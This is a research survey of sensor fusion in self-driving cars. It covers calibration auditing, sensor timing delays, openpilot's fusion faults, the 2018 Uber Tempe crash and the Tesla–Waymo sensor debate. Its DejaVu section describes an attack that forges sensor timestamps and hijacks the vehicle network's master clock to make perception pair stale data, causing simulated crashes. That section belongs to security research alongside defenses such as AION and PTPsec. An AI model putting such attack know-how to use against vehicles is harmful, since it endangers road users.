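Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, show that a better match between camera and LiDAR data can come with a worse calibration. They tested a simple method that shifts the LiDAR data until jumps in depth line up with edges in the image. On 27 drives from the Argoverse 2 dataset, it increased the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24°. It moved away from the true calibration even when they introduced no error. Shadows, leaves and road markings also produce edges in an image. In 93% of the mild cases they examined, the method found a wrong position that matched better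 than the true one.

Combining 20 frames reduced large rotation errors by 2.52° but increased position error by 18 cm. The method's confidence score did little to identify good corrections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.512 for small errors, no better than chance, and 0.649 for large ones. Pooling the two groups gave 0.753, above the target of 0.70, but only because confidence tracked the size of the original error.

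These results don't rule out learned methods, which Ma and Yan didn't test in full. In their final test, on 15 drives, they used the corrections to estimate the car's path. Applying every correction made the estimate worse than leaving the faulty calibration alone. A more cautious version accepted a correction only if repeated attempts agreed, and it accepted none.

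## Camera and LiDAR data paired at the wrong time

Calibration matches the sensors' data in space, but the data also have to match in time. If the software fuses a camera image with an older LiDAR scan, anything that moved in between appears in two places, even if both sensors work and are perfectly calibrated.

### How timestamps decide which data go together

Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and LiDARs make 10 to 20 scans, according to Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. An image therefore often has no scan from exactly the same moment. Each sensor's computer attaches a timestamp t to every message, and the fusion software keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For camera image i, it looks for the LiDAR scan k with the smallest gap

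|t_C(i) − t_L(k)|

and accepts the pair if the gap is within a tolerance, for example 100 ms. ROS 2, the messaging software that Autoware uses, includes a standard tool for this. The tool compares only the timestamps, not the images or point clouds.

A timestamp can differ from the true time of capture. Suppose a camera image has the timestamp 1.000 s and the nearest LiDAR scan has 1.010 s. The reported gap is 10 ms, so the software accepts the pair. But if the LiDAR captured that scan at 0.910 s, the true gap is 90 ms, and the pairing step would not detect it.

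Some mismatch remains even when the timestamps are right, because a spinning LiDAR measures objects in different directions at different moments. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which presents a driving dataset, reports that pairing whole scans with images by timestamp gave an average overlap of 0.37 between matched objects. Matching each object to the image taken closest to when the LiDAR measured it raised the average to 0.46.

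### Ordinary causes of delay

Clock drift, network delays and varying processing times can all put sensor data out of step (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*). Synchronized clocks don't prevent the delays. Fan, Zuo and colleagues at the self-driving company Zoox (2025, *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*) examined a 30-minute recording from a busy area, chosen to strain the car's computers. The cameras and LiDARs shared a clock and captured data in step, but data from one or the other sometimes arrived a full frame (100 ms) late.

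In these cases the timestamps are correct, so the software can calculate how old the data are and allow for it, which it can't do when the timestamps are wrong.

### What one late scan does to the score

If a LiDAR that scans 10 times a second is one scan late, its data are 0.1 s old. A car approaching at 30 m/s then appears 3 m farther away than it is.

Benchmarks may count that car as missed. When a detector places a box of length L a distance s too far forward or back, the ratio of overlap to total area is

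(L − s) / (L + s)

For a car 4.5 m long and an error of 3 m, the overlap is 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.2. KITTI's usual threshold for cars is 0.7, which allows an error of only 0.8 m. A threshold of 0.5 would allow 1.5 m. On nuScenes, a 3 m error counts as a detection at only one of the four distance limits. A detector could therefore find every car and still score close to zero. Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* that an overlap of zero doesn't necessarily mean the detector found nothing.

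Other ways of scoring give milder results. Kuhse and colleagues compared a camera-LiDAR detector's output on mistimed KITTI data with its own output on aligned data. With each sensor up to 100 ms off, the average F1 score was 0.83 and objects were misplaced by an average of 0.27 m. With each up to 600 ms off, the figures were 0.65 and 0.40 m. The position error probably grows so little because it covers only objects the software could still match.

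### The DejaVu attack

Shahriar and colleagues studied an attack they call DejaVu in a paper accepted at the 2026 SaTML conference on machine-learning security. The attacker leaves the images and point clouds intact but gives them the wrong timestamps, so the software pairs data from different moments or treats old data as new. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network.

To measure the effect, they delayed recorded data by up to five frames. They tested two detectors, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. They also tested MMF-JDT, which detects and tracks objects, on KITTI.

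A one-frame LiDAR delay cut MVXNet's mean average precision (mAP) for cars by 88.5%, from 0.841 to 0.097, and its mAP for pedestrians from 0.876 to 0.342. Delaying the camera made almost no difference to MVXNet. BEVFusion's mAP for cars fell from 0.888 to 0.305 when the LiDAR was one frame late, but by only 7.4% when the cameras were.

The tracker depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy for cars by 73%, on a measure that penalizes missed cars, false detections and mix-ups between cars.

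The detectors' results fit their general over-reliance on LiDAR, which supplies most of the information about distance. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a tracker depends less on precise 3D boxes than a detector does. It has to recognize the same car from one frame to the next, and image texture may help more with that than a sparse point cloud. They didn't test this explanation, and they studied only one tracker.

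They also built a small network from four Raspberry Pi computers and automotive Ethernet equipment. Two computers replayed KITTI camera and LiDAR data, and a third paired them with the ROS 2 tool. The fourth, which had no role in perception, took over as the master clock that the others followed. By disturbing that clock, it made the software accept pairs whose true capture times differed by much more than the 100 ms tolerance.

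In a driving simulator, the researchers fed Autoware old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. In one scenario, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the car's estimate of its own position, and the car hit a curb. Autoware's object detection in this setup used mainly LiDAR, so these results provide little evidence about fusion. The researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

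### How much of the loss is due to fusion

Old LiDAR data would also cause errors in a LiDAR-only detector, because every moving object would appear in its old position. Shahriar and colleagues did not test such a detector, so their 88.5% figure doesn't show how much harm fusion caused.

Their BEVFusion results suggest that the age of the data mattered more than the mismatch. When both sensors were one frame late, the data matched again, but mAP for cars fell further, to 0.096. The up-to-date camera images had evidently been helping. (The paper doesn't say whether a nuScenes "frame" is one LiDAR scan, 50 ms, or the 500 ms between labeled frames.)

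For the tracker, the mismatch between sensors mattered more than the delay itself. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered its accuracy by only 1.4%, while random delays of up to five frames, different for each sensor, lowered it by 60.5%. But five KITTI frames last half a second, and a car closing at 30 m/s covers 15 m in that time. Since the shared delay barely changed the accuracy score, the score can't depend much on objects' current positions, which a planner needs.

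Another way to isolate the effect of fusion is to discard the late sensor's data and see whether the result improves. The table combines nuScenes tests from *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) with tests by Fan and colleagues on Zoox's own data. The Zoox scores are F1, and the nuScenes scores are mAP.

| Detector | Late data | Score, all on time | Score with late data | Score without the late sensor |
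|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | LiDAR, 0.5 s | 0.703 | 0.248 | 0.383 |
| UniBEV | LiDAR, 0.5 s | 0.620 | 0.222 | 0.354 |
| CMT | cameras, 0.5 s | 0.703 | 0.612 | 0.617 |
| UniBEV | cameras, 0.5 s | 0.620 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Zoox, cars | cameras, 0.1 s | 0.528 | 0.366 | 0.529 |
| Zoox, pedestrians | cameras, 0.1 s | 0.282 | 0.063 | 0.301 |

The Zoox detector did much better with no images than with images 0.1 s old. The LiDAR and radar data were good enough on their own, so fusion caused the loss. Late LiDAR data also did more harm than having no LiDAR data, at least when the software didn't correct for the delay. However, CMT and UniBEV did hardly any worse with late camera images than with LiDAR alone.

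### Does the type of fusion matter?

Finkenzeller and colleagues tested four detectors on four KITTI drives, with one sensor's data 0.2 to 1.6 s late. The table shows recall (the share of cars found) in urban traffic at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Type of fusion | On time | Camera 0.2 s late | LiDAR 0.2 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | late | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum-ConvNet | image boxes select LiDAR points | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
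| EPNet | feature-level | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| VirConv-L | early | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Late images were about as harmful as late LiDAR data for CLOCs and Frustum-ConvNet. Both compare or combine image boxes with LiDAR data, so an old box can spoil the detection of a car that the LiDAR has measured correctly. EPNet coped with late images but not with late LiDAR data. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) had found the same pattern earlier.

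Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion is probably more robust because the network can use all the raw data. The evidence is weak because they tested only one detector of each type. MVXNet, which DejaVu's designers also classify as early fusion, nearly stopped detecting cars correctly when the LiDAR was one frame late.

VirConv-L's result is also suspiciously good. With LiDAR data 1.6 s old, it still found 74% of the cars, although a car moving at 50 km/h covers 22 m in that time. The detector must have had another source of current distances. It adds "virtual" points, which a separate network normally calculates from the image and the LiDAR data together. If the researchers delayed the LiDAR scans but not these points, the points would still have contained some current LiDAR information. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

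Recall sometimes rose as the delay grew. EPNet found 55% of the cars on the highway when the images were 0.4 s late and 79% when they were 1.6 s late. Finkenzeller and colleagues explain that a second car can reach the spot where the first one was. The sensors then seem to agree, though they recorded different cars, and recall doesn't distinguish between them.

### Correcting for a known delay

The simplest correction uses the car's own movement. If the car has driven 5 m since the LiDAR scan, the software can shift the whole scan by 5 m. This corrects the positions of parked cars but not moving ones.

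Wang and colleagues' method, AsyncBEV, also estimates the velocity of the objects in each cell of the ground map. It multiplies this velocity by the known delay and shifts the features by the resulting distance. For an object moving at 10 m/s and a delay of 0.5 s, the shift is 5 m. The table shows CMT's mAP when the LiDAR data is 0.5 s late.

| Correction | All objects | Stationary objects | Moving objects |
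|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.090 |
| Car's own movement | 0.541 | 0.586 | 0.119 |
| Own movement and AsyncBEV | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.323 |
| LiDAR discarded | 0.383 | 0.295 | 0.147 |
| No delay, original detector | 0.703 | 0.610 | 0.368 |

With a correction for the car's own movement, the detector did better overall using the late LiDAR data than using cameras alone, but still did slightly worse on moving objects. AsyncBEV recovered most of the remaining loss and slowed the detector only from 6.7 to 6.3 frames per second. When the LiDAR data was not delayed, AsyncBEV lowered CMT's mAP from 0.703 to 0.698.

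Fan and colleagues instead added a small amount of mistimed data to the training set, equal to 1.25% of the normal data. When the cameras were 0.1 s late, this raised the F1 score from 0.063 to 0.268 for pedestrians and from 0.366 to 0.521 for cars, with little change on synchronized data. Both versions of the detector received the time offset of every LiDAR and radar point as an input, so the offsets were not enough without mistimed training data. Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a limit, such as 150 ms, and discarding anything older.

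AsyncBEV needs the true delay. If an attacker gives an old scan a new timestamp, the calculated delay is close to zero, so the method shifts almost nothing.

### Protecting the clocks and checking the content

Finkenzeller and colleagues recommend authenticating the messages that synchronize the car's clocks, so that an outsider can't forge them. An attacker could still delay genuine messages, so they also recommend PTPsec, an extension that protects against such delays. They did not measure how well either defense works in a fused system. Even with secure clocks, a compromised sensor computer could attach false timestamps to its own data.

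A second kind of defense checks whether the images and LiDAR scans show the same moment. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) present one such defense, AION, in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a network to turn images and scans into lists of numbers that are similar when they come from the same moment and less similar the farther apart they are in time. AION compares several recent images and scans, finds the order in which they match best, and raises its anomaly score when the best match is poor.

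AION scored 0.92 to 0.98 at detecting attacks on one sensor, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each check took 3.3 ms, a small part of the 50 to 100 ms a car typically has for each frame. But the score doesn't give a false-alarm rate for normal driving, which would have to be very low, because at ten checks a second, a rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

AION failed when the attack froze both sensors' data in the same way, scoring 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes. These scores are far below chance, meaning AION rated the attacked data as more normal than genuine data. The old images and scans still matched each other, and because the scene had stopped changing, each one also matched those just before and after it. A car waiting in an empty street produces the same pattern, so camera and LiDAR data alone can't distinguish the two cases. Shahriar and colleagues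 suggest adding data from motion sensors, which could show that the car is moving while the scene appears to stand still.

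## Choosing which sensor to believe: openpilot and the 2018 Uber crash

Sensors can disagree even when software correctly matches their data in space and time. The software then has to choose between them or combine their data. In a study presented in 2022, Zhong and colleagues looked for crashes in which one sensor's output was correct but the software discarded it. They tested openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. All their results came from a simulator.

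### Fusion faults and fusion errors

Zhong and colleagues define a fusion fault as a fused value that is farther from the truth than the best single sensor's reading, by more than a set tolerance. If T is the true value, F the fused value, Sⱼ the reading of sensor j and τ the tolerance, a fault occurs when

minⱼ |Sⱼ − T| + τ < |F − T|

A faulty LiDAR placed the pedestrian at 30 m when the true distance was 21 m. The camera was off by 1 m and the fused distance by 8.9 m. With a tolerance of 4 m, this was a fusion fault, because the fused error exceeded the camera's error by more than the tolerance (1 + 4 < 8.9). If both sensors had read 30 m, it would not have been a fusion fault, because the software would have had no better reading to use.

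A fusion error is a crash that the fusion method causes. Many fusion faults are harmless, such as misjudging the distance to a car very far ahead.

openpilot uses late fusion. The camera software and the radar each estimate the distance, sideways position and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the fusion step outputs one set of values. Zhong and colleagues set tolerances of 4 m, 1 m and 2.5 m/s for the three quantities. They counted a fault whenever the fused output exceeded at least one tolerance while one of the sensors was within all three.

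### openpilot's rule and the cyclist

The version they tested, openpilot 0.8.5, combined the two sensors with a fixed rule:

1. If the car is moving slower than 4 m/s and something is close ahead, use the closest radar reading.
2. Otherwise, if the camera software is not more than 50% confident of any vehicle ahead, report that there is none.
3. Otherwise, look for a radar reading that matches the camera's estimate. Use the best match, or the camera's estimate if nothing matches.

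Except at low speed, the radar could therefore refine the estimated distance to a vehicle but not establish that one was there. *Radar Tracks*, in the documentation of sunnypilot (a modified version of openpilot), quotes a user who describes the same policy, explaining that the system registers no vehicle ahead if the camera software detects nothing.

In one simulated drive, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 m ahead of the car. The radar read 3.9 m, well within the tolerance. The camera software's best estimate was a vehicle at 11.8 m, with only 13.5% confidence. Step 2 therefore applied, the fusion step reported nothing ahead, and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

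A moment earlier, the same rule had correctly ignored a radar reading of an object at 19.2 m when there was no vehicle ahead in the lane. Zhong and colleagues point out that if the system always used the closest radar reading, that reading might come from a slow vehicle in the next lane, which the car would then never pass.

In another crash, a car changed lanes, hit a second car and blocked the road. The radar measured its position accurately, but the camera software's confidence fell to 49.9%, just below the threshold, so openpilot drove into it. In a third crash, the camera software overestimated the distance to the car ahead. The wrong estimate matched the radar reading of a truck in the next lane better than that of the car ahead, so step 3 selected the truck, and openpilot slowed down too late.

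openpilot also has a forward collision warning, which was switched on throughout. It did not go off in any of the fusion errors the researchers found, so these were integrity failures.

In the openpilot simulations of *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, the camera and radar distances agreed well most of the time. Ordinary driving would therefore rarely reveal a flaw in how the software settles disagreements between the two.

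### Searching for crashes and rerunning them

Zhong and colleagues built a tool called FusED to find these rare cases. It used two simulated roads, a straight local road and a curved highway, with six other vehicles on each. The search could vary 76 settings, including the weather, the lighting, and the vehicles' types, speeds and lane changes.

FusED starts with random scenarios, keeps the most promising ones, and combines and alters them to produce the next set. It looks for scenarios with a low value of

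D − C − 2f

where D measures how much room the car had left to stop behind the vehicle ahead, C is 1 if they collided and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of moments with a fusion fault. A standard search ran 500 simulations of up to 20 seconds each. It found between 23% and 65% more fusion errors than the better of two simpler methods, random search and a similar search without f.

A crash that follows a fusion fault may still have another cause, such as a car cutting in too late for any system to stop. The researchers therefore reran each crash, replacing the fusion rule for the last 2.5 seconds with an ideal one that always picked the sensor reading closest to the truth. They counted the crash as a fusion error if it no longer happened and discarded it otherwise.

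This comparison works only if nothing else changes between the two runs. Normally, varying delays between the simulator and openpilot could determine whether the car crashed. Zhong and colleagues synchronized the two programs to remove these delays. They then repeated 100 crashes and 100 safe drives without changing the rule, and all 200 ended as before.

The ideal choice relies on ground truth, which is available in the simulator but not in a real car. The reruns therefore show that the sensor data contained enough information to avoid the crash, but not that a practical rule could have picked the right sensor. In the cyclist's case, a usable rule would have to accept the radar's 3.9 m reading after rejecting its 19.2 m reading a moment earlier. The test can also miss fusion errors, because combining the two readings well might prevent a crash that choosing the better one does not.

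### More than 150 fusion errors

The researchers ran the same search on a second fusion method, adapted from an example by the software company MathWorks. It tracks vehicles with a Kalman filter. It first discards radar readings of stationary objects outside the car's lane, then matches the remaining camera and radar readings to the vehicles it is already tracking, and outputs the two closest vehicles in the car's lane. With this method, radar readings can update a track even if the camera software has low confidence.

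To avoid counting the same crash repeatedly, Zhong and colleagues treated two fusion errors as distinct only if the car's speed differed noticeably somewhere along the road. The last column shows how many crashes a modified version of the Kalman-filter method avoided.

| Road | Fusion method | Distinct fusion errors | Avoided by the modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local road | openpilot's rule | 52 | 43 |
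| Local road | Kalman filter | 26 | 14 |
| Highway | openpilot's rule | 78 | 67 |
| Highway | Kalman filter | 26 | 13 |

The total is 182, which the paper gives as more than 150. The search deliberately looked for dangerous situations, so this isn't a crash rate. The total also depends on when the ideal choice takes over. In a separate test, switching 1.5 seconds before the crash gave an average of 48.6 distinct errors, and switching 3.5 seconds before gave 58.3.

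Comparing the two methods is more informative because both were tested with the same kind of search, which found 52 fusion errors in the Kalman-filter method and 130 in openpilot's rule. In a typical failure of the Kalman-filter method, another car cut in from the next lane. The radar had measured it accurately, but the method only outputs vehicles already in the car's own lane, so it used a camera estimate that placed the other car too far away.

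Zhong and colleagues suggest two fixes. The first is to combine radar readings with the camera's estimates, as the Kalman-filter method already does, instead of using those estimates to decide whether to use the radar readings. The second is to track vehicles moving sideways toward the car's lane and treat them as possible vehicles ahead before they enter it.

The modified method, which includes both repairs, avoided 110 of the 130 crashes that occurred under openpilot's rule and 27 of the 52 that occurred under the original Kalman-filter method. The second figure isolates the benefit of tracking vehicles that cut in, because nothing else changed. However, the researchers tested the modified method only on crashes they had already found. They did not measure whether it would cause new crashes or brake unnecessarily for vehicles that drift toward the lane but stay out of it.

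The simulation may also have made the radar look better than it is. openpilot's simulator connection had no radar, so Zhong and colleagues added one based on the simulator's radar data. Real radar produces more false returns, for example from metal objects beside the road, which is a reason to require confirmation from the camera.

They searched for difficult traffic and left the sensors intact. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a later tool, FADE, that instead adds faults to the sensor data and checks whether the car still drives safely.

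### Does openpilot still use such a rule?

openpilot now has two ways of controlling speed. In Experimental mode, which comma.ai introduced in *openpilot 0.9.0*, a neural network sets the speed it predicts a human would drive. At that time, the older policy of following the vehicle ahead remained active alongside it.

The other mode, Chill, still uses the older approach. comma.ai's August 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.10*, say that Chill mode "still relies on a classical lead policy", which the company planned to replace. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outside review of the code, found in March 2026 that this policy still combined camera detections with radar. Neither source confirms that the 50% threshold or the order of the steps is unchanged.

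comma.ai reported in its 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, that users of its nightly test version had come to prefer Experimental mode. The network behind that mode doesn't use the separate estimates of the vehicle ahead, except in a fallback. This removes the fixed rule from most decisions but also makes it harder to tell why the car ignored something.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reverses the order of openpilot's rule. The radar locates an obstacle first, and the software then examines only the matching part of the camera image. It has to determine whether anything is there, but not what it is. This could have helped with the cyclist, whom the radar had detected, but it would not help with objects that radar misses, which included most pedestrians in the nuScenes training data.

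### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found no record of a sensor failure on that trip.

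The radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 71 km/h. She was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right lane. The table shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go. "Other" means an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
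| 5.2 | other (from LiDAR) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | forward in the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and forward in the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | forward in the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and on its path |

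The software never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. It registered an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when steering around her was no longer possible.

### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software started again without the earlier positions.

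At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian would have moved 5.6 m, more than the width of a lane, in the four seconds after the LiDAR first detected her. Her positions over that time would have shown clearly that she was crossing. But each time the software reclassified her, it had only her latest position, which doesn't show direction.

Retaining the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some of her tracking history, but it still predicted that she would move along the left lane because it expected vehicles and bicycles to do so. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their speed if it classified them consistently. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design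 that did not consider jaywalking, but that design explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong classification.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system classified objects using LiDAR, radar and cameras together, and prioritized certain tracking methods and more recent observations. The radar estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

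This resembles a fusion fault, since the software apparently failed to carry over information from another sensor. But the investigators' timeline doesn't give the radar's speed estimate or what the cameras detected, so it doesn't show whether another sensor was correct. The radar's estimate may also have helped little, because radar mainly measures movement toward or away from it and the pedestrian was crossing in front of the car.

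After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Uber tested several changes together on the crash that had prompted them, so the simulation doesn't show how much each one contributed.

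### The second without braking

Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, or until the operator took over. During that time, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the second had passed, the software would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the wheel just before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked only afterward.

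The delay was not the only problem with the braking design. The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the impact when the emergency began, traveling at 19.3 m/s. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

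or 29 km/h. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, even without the one-second wait. Uber later removed the wait, raised that limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit.

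### What the NTSB identified as the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was looking down toward her phone from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact, and had spent 34% of the driving time looking in that direction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

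The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian was impaired by drugs and crossed away from a crosswalk.

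The system misclassified the pedestrian and wrongly predicted her path, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't list these perception failures separately. The NTSB instead criticized Uber for not managing the risk from limitations it should have expected in a system still under development. It treated the restrictions on emergency braking as a separate design decision that made testing more dangerous, and found that switching off Volvo's braking system had removed a layer of protection. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.

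## Tesla, Waymo and the argument for fewer kinds of sensor

Tesla builds self-driving cars that use only cameras. It says this lowers costs and is also safer, because a car with one kind of sensor never has to resolve conflicts between different kinds. Waymo, whose robotaxis combine cameras, LiDAR and radar, argues that a car without a human driver needs all three.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla announced in 2021 that from May it would build Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had explained why in a post quoted by InsideEVs: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk chose vision because, he said, it was much more precise. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued that data from the cars' eight cameras had become so much better than the radar's that radar added little.

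Musk went further in a 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025). He wrote that LiDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. He also said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, put the case differently at a conference in January 2026. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," he said, according to New India Abroad (2026). He argued that the cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is extracting it.

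In private, Musk seems to have objected more narrowly, to the available radars rather than to fusion itself. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, he wrote that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would beat cameras alone, but that no good enough radar was available. Some of Tesla's engineers had opposed removing radar. CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars* reports their concern that raindrops or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras and lead to crashes.

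### Waymo's reply

Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, answered the camera-only argument in an August 2026 talk without naming Tesla. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* reports that he agreed cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But for a driverless car meant to be far safer than a human driver, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". One example was a dust storm in Phoenix in which LiDAR could pick out a pedestrian the cameras could barely see.

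The dust storm shows that LiDAR can help, but it doesn't show how safe a camera-only system could eventually become. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the company's mileage as clear evidence that cameras aren't enough. But Waymo's cars carried all three kinds of sensor on those miles, so the mileage can't show how they would have done with cameras alone.

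Dolgov also said that Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before fusing them, but the fusion step still has to resolve any disagreement between sensors. An independent onboard system then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This could stop a dangerous maneuver, but if the checker relies on the same fused list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that list.

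### Cost and scale are a separate argument

According to Contrary Research (2025), Musk argues that LiDAR and radar are too expensive, harder to deploy at scale, and unnecessary for safety. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains why cost and scale matter commercially. Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, and serving that market would take millions of cars. The companies keep their costs confidential, but cameras are certainly cheaper than LiDAR.

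Lower cost could also improve overall safety. Suppose one company can afford a million cars that each cause half as many serious crashes as a human driver, and another can afford 200,000 that each cause 80% fewer. If every car replaces the same amount of human driving, the fleet of cheaper cars prevents about three times as many crashes. But this depends on the cheaper cars being clearly safer than people. If they only match human drivers, as Dolgov expects of camera-only cars, adding more of them prevents no crashes.

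### Is disagreement a defect or a warning?

Removing the radar ends its disagreements with the camera but doesn't correct the camera's errors. If the camera software fails to detect a stopped truck that radar would have detected, a car with only the camera has no conflicting data that could make it slow down.

Musk's question about which sensor wins is still a fair one, because acting on every radar reading would be intolerable if most were false. The answer depends on how often the readings are right and what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an object seen only by the radar is real, H the harm of hitting it and B the harm of braking needlessly, the car should brake when

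p × H > (1 − p) × B

If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the chance that an object is really there exceeds about 0.1%. Braking therefore makes sense if 1 in 100 radar warnings is real, even though that means 99 false alarms for every real object, but not if only 1 in 10,000 is real. The car can also respond more mildly by easing off the accelerator or waiting a few frames for more data.

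A camera-only car in effect resolves every sensor conflict in the camera's favor. openpilot's rule came close to this at normal speeds, and some of its simulated crashes happened when the radar was right. Relying only on cameras doesn't remove all conflicts, because overlapping cameras and successive images can also give inconsistent results.

### Can software learn how far to rely on a poor sensor?

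A second sensor can't make the best possible estimate worse, because the software could ignore it, but in practice the software may give it the wrong weight. Suppose the camera's distance error has a standard deviation of 1 m in clear weather and 20 m in fog, while the radar's is 5 m in both. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the fused distance is as follows.

| Weather | Camera alone | Correct weights | Equal weights | Weights that are correct in clear weather |
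|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 m | 0.98 m | 2.5 m | 0.98 m |
| Fog | 20 m | 4.9 m | 10.3 m | 19.2 m |

The first row supports Tesla's argument. In clear weather the radar can improve the estimate by only 2%, and software that weights both sensors equally makes the estimate two and a half times worse. Since most driving is in good visibility, a team could reasonably find that a poor radar causes more trouble than it prevents. In fog the radar cuts the error by three quarters, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable.

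Learned systems don't always get this right. PointAugmenting scored lower with images than a comparable detector with LiDAR alone, and Zoox's detector did worse with delayed images than with none. But the best fused detectors clearly outscored single-sensor ones on clean data. Musk is therefore right that adding a sensor can reduce safety, but the evidence doesn't support his claim that it generally does.

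### When the cameras are blinded

Elluswamy's claim that cameras capture enough information holds only while they have a usable view. Other cameras can compensate for one dirty lens, but fog affects all of them. A camera-only car then has to detect from the images themselves that they have become unreliable, early enough for someone to take over.

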